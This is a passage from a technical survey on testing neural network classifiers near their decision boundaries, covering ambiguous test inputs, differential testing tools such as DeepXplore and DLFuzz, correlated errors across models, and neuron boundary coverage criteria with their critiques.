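| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99, 73, 36 | 96, 67, 42 | 87, 35, 12 |
| SVHN | 66, 26, 8 | 83, 30, 15 | 95, 22, 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39, 12, 4 | 69, 22, 5 | 87, 54, 37 |
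| ImageNet, teddy bear | 14, 14, 9 | 85, 71, 23 | 87, 82, 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 25, 20, 15 | 99, 86, 44 | 73, 73, 63 |

Across all tasks, only 363 of the 1,104 apparent failures, or about a third, were valid images that had kept their label. This count is cautious because images on which the two people disagreed do not count as valid.

The diffusion model was clearly best on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and worst on the two digit datasets. Maryam and colleagues write that it preserved up to 32 times as many labels as the GAN on CIFAR-10, but their counts are 37 and 5, a difference of 32, so "times" is probably a slip. The diffusion model took one to two seconds per image, while the other two models took a few hundredths of a second at most.

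The larger steps found failures faster, and Maryam and colleagues saw no clear sign that these steps made the images less valid or changed more labels. They attribute this partly to a rule that keeps every number in the code within the range observed for that model.

### Why a well-placed boundary produces images with no correct answer

Both studies leave a more basic problem for boundary testing unsolved. Suppose a generator turns a 5 into a 6 in six steps, and a tester shows the images to a large group of people and two networks. The figures in this table are invented.

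| Image | People who see a 5 | People who see a 6 | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 100% | 0% | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 80% | 20% | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 20% | 80% | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 0% | 100% | 6 | 6 |

A search that stops when the output changes returns image 2 for network B and image 4 for network A. Image 2 is a real failure because everyone sees a 5 in it. Image 4 has no correct answer, and network A's boundary is about as well placed as it could be. A tool that assumes inputs keep their original labels would still record one failure for each network.

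Requiring a confident human label removes image 4. This is fairer to network A, but it also discards the evidence that the network's boundary is in the right place. If the generator had returned static instead, the tester would have discarded that too, so the two results would look the same.

Requiring two people to agree on each image does not solve the problem either. Two randomly chosen people would both see a 5 in image 4 a quarter of the time, so the check would still confirm a quarter of such images as failures. The published percentages are also hard to interpret. SINVAD's 58% on MNIST could come from a mixture of clear fives and clear other digits, or from images that were nearly all ambiguous. The same is true of Mimicry's MNIST images, in which people saw the original digit about as often as the target.

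### Graded labels and deliberately ambiguous test sets

*Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) defines an input x as truly ambiguous if P(c | x) > 0 for more than one class c, where P(c | x) is the probability that x belongs to class c. Images 3, 4 and 5 meet this definition. Whether an input is truly ambiguous depends only on the task, whereas a decision boundary depends on the particular network.

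They point out that if ambiguous images separate two classes, a well-trained network's boundary should run through them. If it runs elsewhere, as network B's does, the network misclassifies the clear images between its boundary and the ambiguous ones. Adding these clear images to the training data should improve the network, but adding ambiguous ones may not.

Graded labels replace a single label, such as "5", with a probability for each class. Image 4's label would be 0.5 for "5" and 0.5 for "6". A network with confidences of 0.48 for "5" and 0.52 for "6" would match this label closely, while one that gave "6" a confidence of 0.99 would be overconfident, even though both networks output "6".

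Ambiguous images are rare in ordinary test sets. Weiss and colleagues examined the 300 MNIST test images on which a classifier was least certain and judged only 18 potentially ambiguous. They therefore built a generator, AmbiGuess, which trains a separate autoencoder for each pair of classes. The training pushes the codes for the two classes into clusters with a gap between them, and codes from the gap produce images that mix the two classes. A second network estimates how well a code fits each cluster. These two estimates, scaled to add up to one, become the image's label, which gives a probability for each class. The test set keeps only images whose two probabilities differ by at most 0.25.

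The researchers evaluated AmbiGuess's images by measuring how often a classifier's two most likely classes were the two that AmbiGuess had mixed. For MNIST, this was 95% when the training data included other AmbiGuess images, but only 32% when it did not. The 95% figure shows that networks can learn AmbiGuess's labels. It is weaker evidence that people would find the images ambiguous, because the labels come from a network and the only human check was the researchers' own inspection of samples.

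AmbiGuess produces the same test set for every network. This is useful for comparing networks but does not show where a particular network's boundary is. For that, a tester would do better to collect graded labels from people for the images a boundary search returns. This is affordable if the search returns only a few dozen images, but the labels would be rough. With 20 people per image, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points when they are evenly split.

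### Excluding regions from scoring

An easier remedy is to stop counting failures where the correct answer is in doubt. Downing and Bultan, in *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks*, present a tool, MuL2, that does this without human input. It draws a sphere of radius r around each of many correctly classified images and assumes that everything inside the sphere should have that image's label. If the spheres around images of a 5 and a 6 overlap, the tool does not count failures in the overlap.

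MuL2 discarded few failures. For one MNIST classifier, it discarded 279 of 15,573, or 1.8%. It discarded 2.8% for a second MNIST classifier and 3.6% for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10.

Downing and Bultan call the discarded failures false positives, but the tool identifies them by pixel distance. Two spheres of radius r overlap only if their centres are less than 2r apart, so the excluded region depends on r and on which labelled images are nearby. The rule may therefore keep an image that could be either a 5 or a 6, or discard a clear 5. MuL2 creates its images by adding random noise, which rarely turns one digit into another. A tool that bends strokes would probably produce many more ambiguous images, and this rule might miss most of them.

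### Model judges

Recent work uses AI models to make these judgements. *DeepNaqqal* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) presents a validator designed to match human judgement better than the earlier automatic ones. It predicts whether an image is valid but, according to *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026), does not address the expected answer.

Duan and colleagues also check label preservation. Their tool tests models that take an image and a text together, for example to answer a question about a photograph. A separate vision-language model receives the original input, its correct answer and the changed input. It then classifies the answer as preserved or changed, marks the input as invalid, or abstains. It receives the tested model's output only in a second step, so that output cannot influence its assessment of the correct answer.

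In the main experiment, the judge confirmed 81.7% of 148,314 apparent failures and found that the correct answer had changed in another 14.8%. People who checked samples of the confirmed failures agreed with the judge on 89% to 95% of them, depending on the task and type of failure. In 8.3% of the apparent failures where the tool had changed both the image and the text, the judge found that the two changes together altered the correct answer, although neither did alone. Checking each change separately would miss these cases.

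This accuracy may not carry over to boundary search. Before testing, the tool filters out inputs whose correct answer has probably changed, whereas a boundary search looks for doubtful cases. The judge also has no option for an input with two defensible answers. It could abstain on image 4, but then the image would again be discarded along with the unusable ones.

The wording of the question can also affect a judge's answer. *Pristine Models* (2026) reports that asking a vision-language judge a separate yes-or-no question about each category made it answer yes too often. To correct this, the paper showed the judge all the categories at once and required visible evidence for each one selected. A judge asked whether an image "is still a 5" could make the same mistake on exactly the images that a boundary search returns. It would probably be safer to ask which digits a person could reasonably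 see, without naming the seed's label.

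## Disagreement between networks as a sign of a boundary

Collecting human judgements for every generated image is slow, so some test generators compare networks with each other instead. Differential testing runs two or more programs for the same task on the same input and reports any difference between their outputs. If the input has a single right answer, a difference means that at least one program has failed.

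That condition often fails near a boundary. In the invented series of images that turned a 5 into a 6, networks A and B disagreed on images 2 and 3. Everyone saw a 5 in image 2, so network B was wrong about it. If the networks had disagreed on image 4, which people read as a 5 as often as a 6, there would have been no error to find.

### The space between two boundaries

The one-number network should switch from "low" to "high" at 0.50 but switches at 0.53. If a second network switches at 0.51, the two disagree only from 0.51 up to 0.53, where the first network is wrong, though the tester can't tell from the comparison which one is wrong. From 0.50 up to 0.51, both networks wrongly answer "low", so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. If the second network switched at 0.48 instead, the two networks' errors would lie on opposite sides of the intended boundary, and the comparison would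 reveal all of them.

Comparing the two networks could also reveal the first network's isolated failure region between 0.80 and 0.82, if the second network handles that range correctly and the tester tries an input there.

The same reasoning applies to images. If two networks agree on an image and someone gradually changes it, they can start to disagree only when the image crosses a decision boundary of at least one network. The inputs on which they disagree fill the space between their boundaries, which is smaller when the boundaries are closer together.

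### How DeepXplore searches for disagreements

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, present a tool of the same name that searches this space. It starts from an unlabelled seed that all the networks put in the same class, c. It then picks one network, j, at random and changes the seed to increase

Σ F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ × F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ × f_n(x)

F_k(x)[c] is network k's confidence that input x belongs to class c, and the sum runs over all networks except j. The sum keeps the other networks at their original prediction, while the second term pushes network j away from it. In the last term, f_n(x) is the output of a neuron n that no test has activated yet. This term steers the search toward inputs that use more of the network. The tester sets the weights λ₁ and λ₂.

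Suppose three networks each have a confidence of 0.90 in "car", λ₁ is 1, and λ₂ is 0. The score is 0.90 + 0.90 − 0.90, or 0.90. If darkening the photograph lowers network j's confidence to 0.35 and the other two networks' to 0.80, the score rises to 1.25. The search follows the gradient of this score, so it needs access to the networks' internals. It stops once the networks give different answers.

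DeepXplore limits how an image can change. One setting adds the same amount to every pixel, to imitate a change in lighting. Another changes a single small rectangle, and a third adds many tiny black patches that resemble dirt on a lens. Under the lighting setting, the search can only make the seed image darker or brighter, and it looks for a brightness at which one network's prediction has changed and another's has not.

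Pei and colleagues tested three networks on each of five datasets, with 2,000 seed inputs per run. The image counts in the table come from the lighting setting. To keep Android apps working, the tool could only add entries to the file that declares an app's permissions and components.

| Task | Networks | Accuracy | Disagreements found per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | three LeNets | 98.3–99.0% | 827–1,968 |
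| ImageNet photographs | VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet50 | 92.6–96.4% (right class in top five) | 1,969–1,996 |
| Steering a car | three versions of Nvidia's DAVE-2 | – | 1,720–1,930 |
| Malicious PDF files | three small networks | 96.2–96.5% | 789–1,253 |
| Malicious Android apps | three small networks | 92.7–98.6% | 2,000 |

In one driving example, a network steered left on a bend, but when the image was slightly darker it steered right, into the guard rail. The counts show that a change in brightness can make ImageNet classifiers disagree on nearly any photograph, but they do not measure how often the classifiers fail in use. Pei and colleagues count every disagreement as erroneous behaviour, although people in Riccio and Tonella's later study judged some of DeepXplore's images invalid.

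Another experiment supports the geometric picture. Pei and colleagues compared a small digit classifier with slightly different versions of itself. When the networks differed by four filters per layer, the search took about 19 steps on average to find a disagreement, and when they differed by one filter, it took about 70. When the training sets differed by 10,000 images, the search took about 257 steps, and when they differed by 100, it took about 616. When they differed by a single image, the search found no disagreement within 1,000 steps.

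Disagreements between networks can also help find mislabelled training data. Pei and colleagues relabelled 30% of the nines in a training set as ones, then searched for images that a network trained on the clean data classified as 9 and a network trained on the altered data classified as 1. By looking for the training images most similar to these, they identified 95.6% of the mislabelled images. This method requires a network trained on clean data, which someone who suspects their data is mislabelled may not have.

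### DLFuzz compares a network with itself

DeepXplore needs at least two networks for the same task. Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *DLFuzz*, avoid this by comparing a network's answer for an image with its answer for a slightly altered copy. Their search increases

(sum of the confidences in the next k classes) − (confidence in the original class) + λ × (sum of the outputs of m chosen neurons)

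By default, k is 4 and m is 10. The first two parts push the image across the boundary of its class, and the last part again steers the search toward using more neurons.

On the six image classifiers from the DeepXplore experiments, DLFuzz found on average more than four times as many misclassified images as DeepXplore, with changes about 90% smaller. DeepXplore makes visible changes deliberately, so smaller changes are not clearly an advantage, but they do help preserve the images' correct labels. Guo and colleagues checked all 366 images they generated with DLFuzz and found that each still showed the same thing as the original. Riccio and Tonella's crowdworkers mostly agreed with this finding, except on images of house numbers.

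Comparing a network with itself tests whether an answer is stable under small changes, so it can miss a misplaced boundary. The one-number network outputs "low" for both 0.510 and 0.512, so DLFuzz's check would report nothing, although both answers are wrong. If the network's boundary were exactly at 0.50, the check would still report 0.499 and 0.501 as a failure.

Comparing a language model's answers can also miss errors that the answers share. *FirmCORe* (2026), a benchmark about collaboration between companies, tested models on the same questions in two languages. The models gave the same wrong answer in both languages to 21.5% to 38.8% of the questions, depending on the model.

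### How many errors agreement hides

Pei and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot find a mistake that all the networks share. They consider this a minor problem because developers mostly build and train networks independently.

Suppose two networks each answer 10,000 inputs and each gets 100 wrong, an error rate of 1%. On 50 of the inputs, they give the same wrong answer. The comparison misses those 50 but reveals the other 50 errors of each network, because in those cases the other network is either right or wrong in a different way. It therefore reveals half of each network's errors. In general, the share revealed is

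1 − s / e

where e is a network's error rate and s is the rate at which both give the same wrong answer. If the errors were independent, both networks would be wrong on about one input in 10,000, and the comparison would reveal at least 99% of each network's errors.

Agreement is still some evidence of correctness in this example. The networks agree on at least 9,900 inputs and are wrong on 50 of those, so an answer they agree on is wrong about 0.5% of the time, compared with 1% for either network alone.

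### Shared errors in ordinary programs

Engineers once made the same assumption about ordinary software. Some argued that they could test two independently written programs on huge numbers of inputs and treat an output as correct whenever the programs agreed. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently.

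Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million random tests and compared its results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test in 1,255 cases, when about 126 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

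Some pairs of programs failed together much more often than others. One program failed 97 tests, and a program from the other university also failed 94 of them. Knight and Leveson counted these shared failures whether or not the wrong outputs matched, so comparing the two programs' outputs might still have revealed some of the 94. If the outputs matched on all 94, the comparison would have missed 97% of the first program's failures.

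In one of the shared mistakes, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, and rounding caused wrong results in borderline cases. This mistake rarely made two programs fail on the same test, but it shows that people who work separately can mishandle the same boundary.

Supporters of multi-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), a partial replication by Hatton also found that failures were not independent. Hatton later showed that using several versions can still improve reliability. This is consistent with the worked example, where comparing two networks catches half of the errors.

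### Shared errors in language models

Most of the recent evidence comes from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on thousands of multiple-choice questions. In one collection of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In another collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't measure the share of errors that comparing two models would miss.

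Random picking is also a low baseline for how often two models choose the same wrong answer, because a question may have one wrong option that looks especially plausible. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) adjusts for this. The adjustment helps explain why two models agree. But as Knight and Leveson said of programs, in operation it matters only that they fail together, and comparing the models' answers misses a shared error whatever its cause. A third model would probably choose the misleading option too.

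Using models from different companies may not reduce shared errors much. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied language models that judge other models' answers. On one benchmark, the errors of leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, close to the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one, whose weights anyone can download, was only 0.07. A tester might therefore learn more by adding a somewhat weaker model of a different kind than by adding another leading one.

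*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), however, reports a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini, the two best models in its comparison. This is weak evidence against the general pattern because it covers one pair of models on 62 tasks.

With more than two models, a tester can take a majority vote, as Pei and colleagues did to label new training images. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

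Yet the same 15 models would be good at detecting errors. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so all 15 could agree on a wrong answer on at most 1.6%. The best model was wrong on 9.5%, so more than four fifths of its errors would show up as disagreements. Somebody would still have to work out which model was right, and in many of the disagreements only a weak model would have failed.

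These models answered written questions, so the percentages do not apply to image classifiers. Measuring the distance between the boundaries of different image classifiers gives more direct evidence.

### How far boundaries move between networks

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, started at a test image x, moved in a fixed direction d, and recorded how far they got before a model changed its answer. They repeated this with a second model and took the difference:

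distance between boundaries = |MinDist_d(f₁, x) − MinDist_d(f₂, x)|

They used three kinds of direction: towards the nearest test image of another class, towards an altered image that fools the first model, and towards a random input. For most pairs of models and directions, the two boundaries were closer to each other than to the test image.

For two neural networks trained on MNIST, the average distance from an image to the first network's boundary was 1.64, measured in the direction that fools that network. The two networks' boundaries were on average 0.32 apart in the same direction. Altering an image just enough to cross the first network's boundary may therefore leave the second network's answer unchanged, but moving it well past that boundary will usually change both networks' answers. The distance between the boundaries rose to 0.63 when the second network had also been trained on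 such altered images.

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reports that the boundaries of different image classifiers line up well around an image, but that the classifiers assign different classes beyond those boundaries.

In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) measured how much a boundary changes when the same network is trained again. They took three images from CIFAR-10 and placed a grid of 2,500 points on the plane through them, so that each point is a pixel-by-pixel blend of the three. Their reproducibility score is the share of points that two networks put in the same class, averaged over 500 such planes. The table gives the scores for repeated training runs with a standard training method.

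| Network design | Reproducibility | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.7% | 95.3% |
| VGG | 80.9% | 93.1% |
| Vision transformer | 75.1% | 75.5% |
| MLP-Mixer | 66.5% | 82.0% |

Two runs of ResNet-18 disagreed on about 16% of the points. They could disagree on at most 9.4% of the ordinary test images, because each run gets only 4.7% of those wrong. Disagreement is probably higher on the points because many of them are blends with no right answer. Wider networks had more reproducible boundaries.

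Somepalli and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes on data in which a fifth of the labels were wrong. When a network was just large enough to fit its training data, its class regions broke into many small fragments that differed between training runs. Retraining such a network would probably remove some isolated failure regions and create others.

### Boundary tests after compression or retraining

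Developers often compress a network before using it, for example by rounding its weights, and can then compare the compressed version with the original. Suppose a classifier outputs "high" when 1.89x − 1 is above zero, so its boundary is at about 0.529. Rounding the weight to 1.9 moves the boundary to about 0.526. The two versions disagree only between these values, and if the intended boundary is at 0.50, the compressed version is correct there. The comparison shows what compression changed, but not whether it made the classifier worse. It also does not reveal that both versions are wrong over the wider range between 0.50 and 0.526.

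Another way to get a smaller network is distillation, which trains a "student" network on the outputs of a "teacher". Somepalli and colleagues found that, in almost every combination of student and teacher they tried, distillation made the student's boundaries more like the teacher's than the usual training did. The student's boundary is therefore probably wrong in some of the same places as the teacher's, which makes the student a poor choice for checking the teacher.

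Retraining limits how long boundary tests stay useful. Suppose a tester has saved 0.529 and 0.531, the pair on either side of the one-number network's boundary, and retraining moves that boundary to 0.515. Both saved tests now pass, but the network still gets 0.51 wrong. The tester would have to search again for the new boundary. Tests at 0.499 and 0.501 would have caught the fault before and after retraining, because the intended boundary has not moved. For images, the equivalent would be clear examples close to the point where people start to disagree, and finding those requires human judgement.

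## Neuron boundary coverage

DeepXplore and DLFuzz compare outputs and also steer their searches towards inputs that use more of the network's neurons. A neuron is a unit that computes one number, its activation, from the numbers it receives. Neuron coverage, which Pei and colleagues introduced, is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. They modelled it on code coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests run. Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons in which coverage is 67% at a threshold of 0 and 17% at 0.75.

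Neuron boundary coverage is a later variant of neuron coverage that counts only extreme activations. Its boundaries are limits on the activations of single neurons, although its name suggests a link to boundary value testing.

### Counting activations outside the training range

Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, found that neuron coverage was almost the same whether or not the tests included images altered to fool the network. They attribute this partly to using the same threshold for every neuron, since some neurons usually have large activations and others small ones. Their criteria instead give each neuron n its own limits, low_n and high_n, which are its lowest and highest activations on the training data. The values below low_n and above high_n form the neuron's "corner-case region".

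A test covers a neuron's upper corner if it pushes the activation above high_n, and its lower corner if it pushes the activation below low_n. If N is the set of all neurons, U the set whose upper corner some test covers, and L the set whose lower corner some test covers, then

neuron boundary coverage = (|U| + |L|) / (2 × |N|)

strong neuron activation coverage = |U| / |N|

Suppose a network has 100 neurons, and the tests produce activations above 14 of the upper limits and below 6 of the lower limits. Neuron boundary coverage is (14 + 6) / 200, or 10%, and strong neuron activation coverage is 14 / 100, or 14%. A related measure, k-multisection neuron coverage, divides the range between each neuron's limits into k equal sections and measures the share of sections that the tests reach.

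Full neuron boundary coverage is often impossible. Many networks use neurons that replace any negative result with zero, so if such a neuron has output zero on the training data, no test can make its output lower.

### Why a neuron's limit is not a boundary value

In the coolant check, the specification requires different behaviour at 109 and 110 degrees, but nothing requires a network to behave differently on either side of high_n, which is just the largest activation that the training data produced. If a developer recorded the limits again with one unusual image added, some could move even though the network had not changed.

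A small version of the one-number network shows that the two kinds of boundary can have little to do with each other. It has two neurons, A = x and B = 1 − x, and outputs "high" if A − B is above 0.06, that is, when x is above 0.53. The correct answer still changes at x = 0.50. The training inputs ran from 0.1 to 0.9, so both neurons have limits of 0.1 and 0.9.

| Input | A | B | Output | Correct answer | Limits crossed |
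|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | low | low | A's lower, B's upper |
| 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.48 | low | high | none |
| 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.46 | high | high | none |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | high | high | A's upper, B's lower |

The tests at 0.05 and 0.95 reach 100% on both measures and find nothing wrong. The tests at 0.52 and 0.54 lie on either side of the decision boundary and expose the fault, but they score 0%. A tester who tried to maximize coverage would choose inputs farther from the fault.

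Real networks have far more neurons, and an input that pushes many of them beyond their limits is probably unlike the training data. If networks fail more often on unfamiliar inputs, coverage could still help find failures, but only experiments can show whether it does.

### How attacks changed coverage

Ma and colleagues tested three small digit classifiers and two large ImageNet classifiers. They first measured coverage with ordinary test images, 10,000 for MNIST and 5,000 for ImageNet. They then added an equal number of adversarial images, which are images altered slightly to make the network fail. They used four attacks, FGSM, BIM, JSMA and CW, but could not get JSMA to run on the ImageNet classifiers. The table lists strong neuron activation coverage.

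| Network | Neurons | Ordinary tests | + FGSM | + BIM | + JSMA | + CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 52 | 38.5% | 42.3% | 46.2% | 42.3% | 40.4% |
| LeNet-4 | 148 | 13.5% | 16.2% | 18.9% | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| LeNet-5 | 268 | 14.9% | 16.4% | 20.2% | 23.5% | 14.9% |
| VGG-19 | 16,168 | 4.6% | 10.5% | 9.8% | – | 4.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 94,059 | 4.7% | 7.0% | 13.1% | – | 5.4% |

Coverage usually rose, and Ma and colleagues conclude that raising it could to some extent improve fault detection. But the CW images did not raise coverage on LeNet-4 or LeNet-5, even though they were designed to make those networks fail. Ma and colleagues suggest that CW's changes are too small to alter the network's internal behaviour much.

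Adding any new images tends to raise coverage, whether or not the network gets them wrong. Suppose the training and test images come from the same source, so that a neuron's highest activation is equally likely to occur on any of them. With n training images and m test images, the chance that it occurs on a test image, and therefore exceeds the training limit, is

m / (n + m)

For MNIST this is 10,000 / 70,000, or 14.3%, close to the measured 13.5% for LeNet-4 and 14.9% for LeNet-5. By the same formula, another 10,000 ordinary digits would raise coverage to 25%. Among the attacks, only JSMA raised it that far, and only on LeNet-4. Adversarial images are altered copies of the test images, so they should add less coverage than new digits. Even so, the results on these two networks are little evidence that coverage rises because of errors rather than because of new images.

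The ImageNet results are harder to explain in this way. The formula predicts coverage below 1%, but coverage on ResNet-50 rose from 4.7% to 13.1%, which suggests that BIM's changes do push neurons to unusual values. These values may or may not be related to the resulting errors.

In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) addressed it for language models. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made small changes to words or characters. In one set of altered texts, the model's answer stayed the same (noise), and in the other it changed (adversarial). They then added each set to the original texts and measured the increase in coverage. The table gives the increases in percentage points, averaged over each type of model.

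| Model type | Boundary coverage: noise | Adversarial | Strong activation coverage: noise | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder-only, such as Llama-2 | 21.6 | 22.1 | 21.8 | 22.6 |
| Encoder-only, such as BERT | 19.3 | 19.8 | 19.4 | 20.1 |
| Encoder-decoder, such as T5 | 20.8 | 19.9 | 20.6 | 20.9 |

Typing errors that fooled the model raised neuron boundary coverage by almost exactly as much as harmless ones did, about 20 points. Most of the differences were statistically significant, but they are too small to help a tester tell a test suite that exposes failures from one that doesn't.

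### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the original neuron coverage measure by trying to raise it. They took two standard attacks, CW and PGD, and added a term that rewards more even activation across each layer, which makes inactive neurons fire. By varying the settings, they produced 2,095 test suites containing more than 200,000 images for eight networks that classified digits or small photographs, or steered a car.

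They then calculated how coverage correlated with three properties of the suites, with 64 results for each. For the attacks' success rate, 2 correlations were strongly positive and 33 were negative. For how natural the images looked, 1 was strongly positive and 44 were negative. For how evenly the network's predictions were spread over the possible outputs, 3 were strongly positive and 21 were negative.

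The result for attack success is partly due to the design, because a search with two goals will often do worse on the first than a search with that goal alone. The result for naturalness matters more for boundary testing. Maximizing coverage does not require keeping images recognizable, so a generator can drift out of the validity domain and still appear to make progress.

*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) tested more directly whether coverage correlates with the number of faults, using 210 configurations. These combined six model-dataset pairs, seven coverage criteria (including DeepGauge's) and five test-set sizes. Significant positive correlations were rare, and no criterion showed them consistently.

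Retraining on coverage-driven tests has also had disappointing results. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) retrained networks on tests generated by a tool called DeepHunter. According to a replication, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the original study found that the networks' quality did not rise with coverage, and that DeepHunter was less effective than PGD, which follows the gradient of the network's error and ignores coverage. The replication also found coverage-driven methods less effective than gradient-based ones.

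### What the criteria may still be good for

*DeepHunter* (2018) provides some evidence in favor of coverage. It reports that its coverage-guided tests ranked networks of known quality largely in the right order, which shows that the tests were informative, but not that coverage made them so. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the faults credited to high coverage in earlier work more likely came from searching for adversarial examples. It found such examples throughout the space that the criteria divide up, so a search for them could succeed almost anywhere.

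Another defence is that coverage was never meant to count faults. Ma and colleagues point out that higher coverage does not guarantee new defects in ordinary software either. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, add that a suite of only edge cases may find many faults and still have low coverage, because it leaves the ordinary cases untested. This is a reasonable defence of k-multisection coverage, which rewards tests for reaching all parts of the normal range, but a weaker one of neuron boundary coverage, which gives no credit for typical inputs. The tests at 0.05 and 0.95 reached 100% without including any typical inputs.

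Ren and colleagues found better support for coverage as a measure of variety. They compared varied texts with an equally large set made by repeatedly altering a small sample. On a classification task with Llama-2, neuron boundary coverage was 45% for the varied texts and 26% for the altered ones. With BERT, it was 50% and 32%. Coverage was also higher for a suite drawn equally from two classes than for one of the same size drawn from a single class. In all these comparisons, strong neuron activation coverage was also higher for the more varied suite. A tester could therefore use either measure to detect a repetitive suite, although counting the labels would be a simpler way to check the balance of classes.

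The criteria remain in use. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents DNNCov, a tool that reports both measures, and applies it to networks including TaxiNet, which is used in autonomy.

Other researchers have tried to replace the limits. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (2018) argues that such criteria ignore how far activations differ, so an activation just above the limit counts the same as one far beyond it. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues introduced Neural Coverage (NLC), which has no limits or thresholds. It measures how widely the activations in each layer vary and how strongly they vary together.

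Kim and colleagues show that adding tests can lower NLC's variance-based score. If two tests give a neuron activations of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with activations of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues ignore tests that lower the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. Starting with 5 and −5 gives a final score of 62.5, while starting with 10 and −10 gives 100. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the order of the tests lowered the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum that a tester could use to decide when to stop. Neuron boundary coverage, by contrast, never falls when tests are added, does not depend on their order and cannot exceed 100%.

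### Activation ranges as a warning during use

A monitor can also use the recorded limits while a network is running. It compares each neuron's activation with that neuron's limits and flags the input as unfamiliar if any activation falls outside them. This does not require knowing the correct output and takes only two comparisons per neuron.

DeepGauge's figures give a rough idea of how well this would work. If new digits come from the same source as the 60,000 training images, each has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of exceeding a given neuron's upper limit. LeNet-5 has 268 neurons, so fewer than 0.5% of ordinary digits should set off a warning at the upper limits. But on ResNet-50, 5,000 ordinary photographs exceeded the upper limits of about 4,400 neurons, or nearly one neuron per photograph. The totals don't show how these neurons were distributed. If they were spread evenly over the photographs,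 the monitor would warn about most photographs, but they might all have come from a few odd ones.

A designer could reduce false alarms by widening the range. Ma and colleagues also measured coverage with each upper limit raised by one standard deviation of the neuron's activations. On ResNet-50, this cut the share of limits exceeded from 4.7% to 1.3% for ordinary photographs, and from 13.1% to 6.1% when the BIM images were included. With the CW images included instead, the share was 1.4%. A monitor with these wider limits would probably still flag many BIM images but miss most CW images.

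Checking neurons one at a time also misses unusual combinations, such as two neurons that were never strongly active together in training. A value can also be unusual without being extreme. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes a newer criterion, Neuron Activation Coverage, that estimates how common each activation value is on familiar data, so it could flag a value that falls in a gap between two common ones. These monitors would probably all miss the two-neuron network's wrong answer for the input 0.52, because both activations are in the middle of their normal range.

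## Uncertainty and surprise as measures of distance to the boundary

The input 0.52 does not trigger an activation warning, although it is 0.01 from the two-neuron network's decision boundary at 0.53. A tester who could measure that distance would check 0.52 early. Test prioritization methods aim to order large sets of unlabelled inputs in a similar way, so that people label the most likely failures first.

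Finding the exact distance to a large network's boundary takes a separate search for every input, so testers use scores that take less computation. Some measure how uncertain the network's output is, and others measure how unfamiliar its activations are. Neither kind measures distance to the boundary itself, and some failures score low on both.

### The distance to a boundary

A classifier computes a raw score for each class before it converts the scores into confidences. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) defines the boundary between two classes as the set of inputs at which their raw scores are equal. If f_i(x) and f_j(x) are the two scores, the lead of class i is

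g(x) = f_i(x) − f_j(x)

and the boundary is where g(x) = 0.

For a linear classifier, g(x) = w · x + b, where w holds one weight for each input value. Moving the input by δ changes the lead by w · δ. This change is at most ‖w‖ × ‖δ‖, and it reaches that size only when the move is parallel to w. The shortest way to the boundary is therefore straight against w, which explains the formula from the earlier example of a linear digit classifier:

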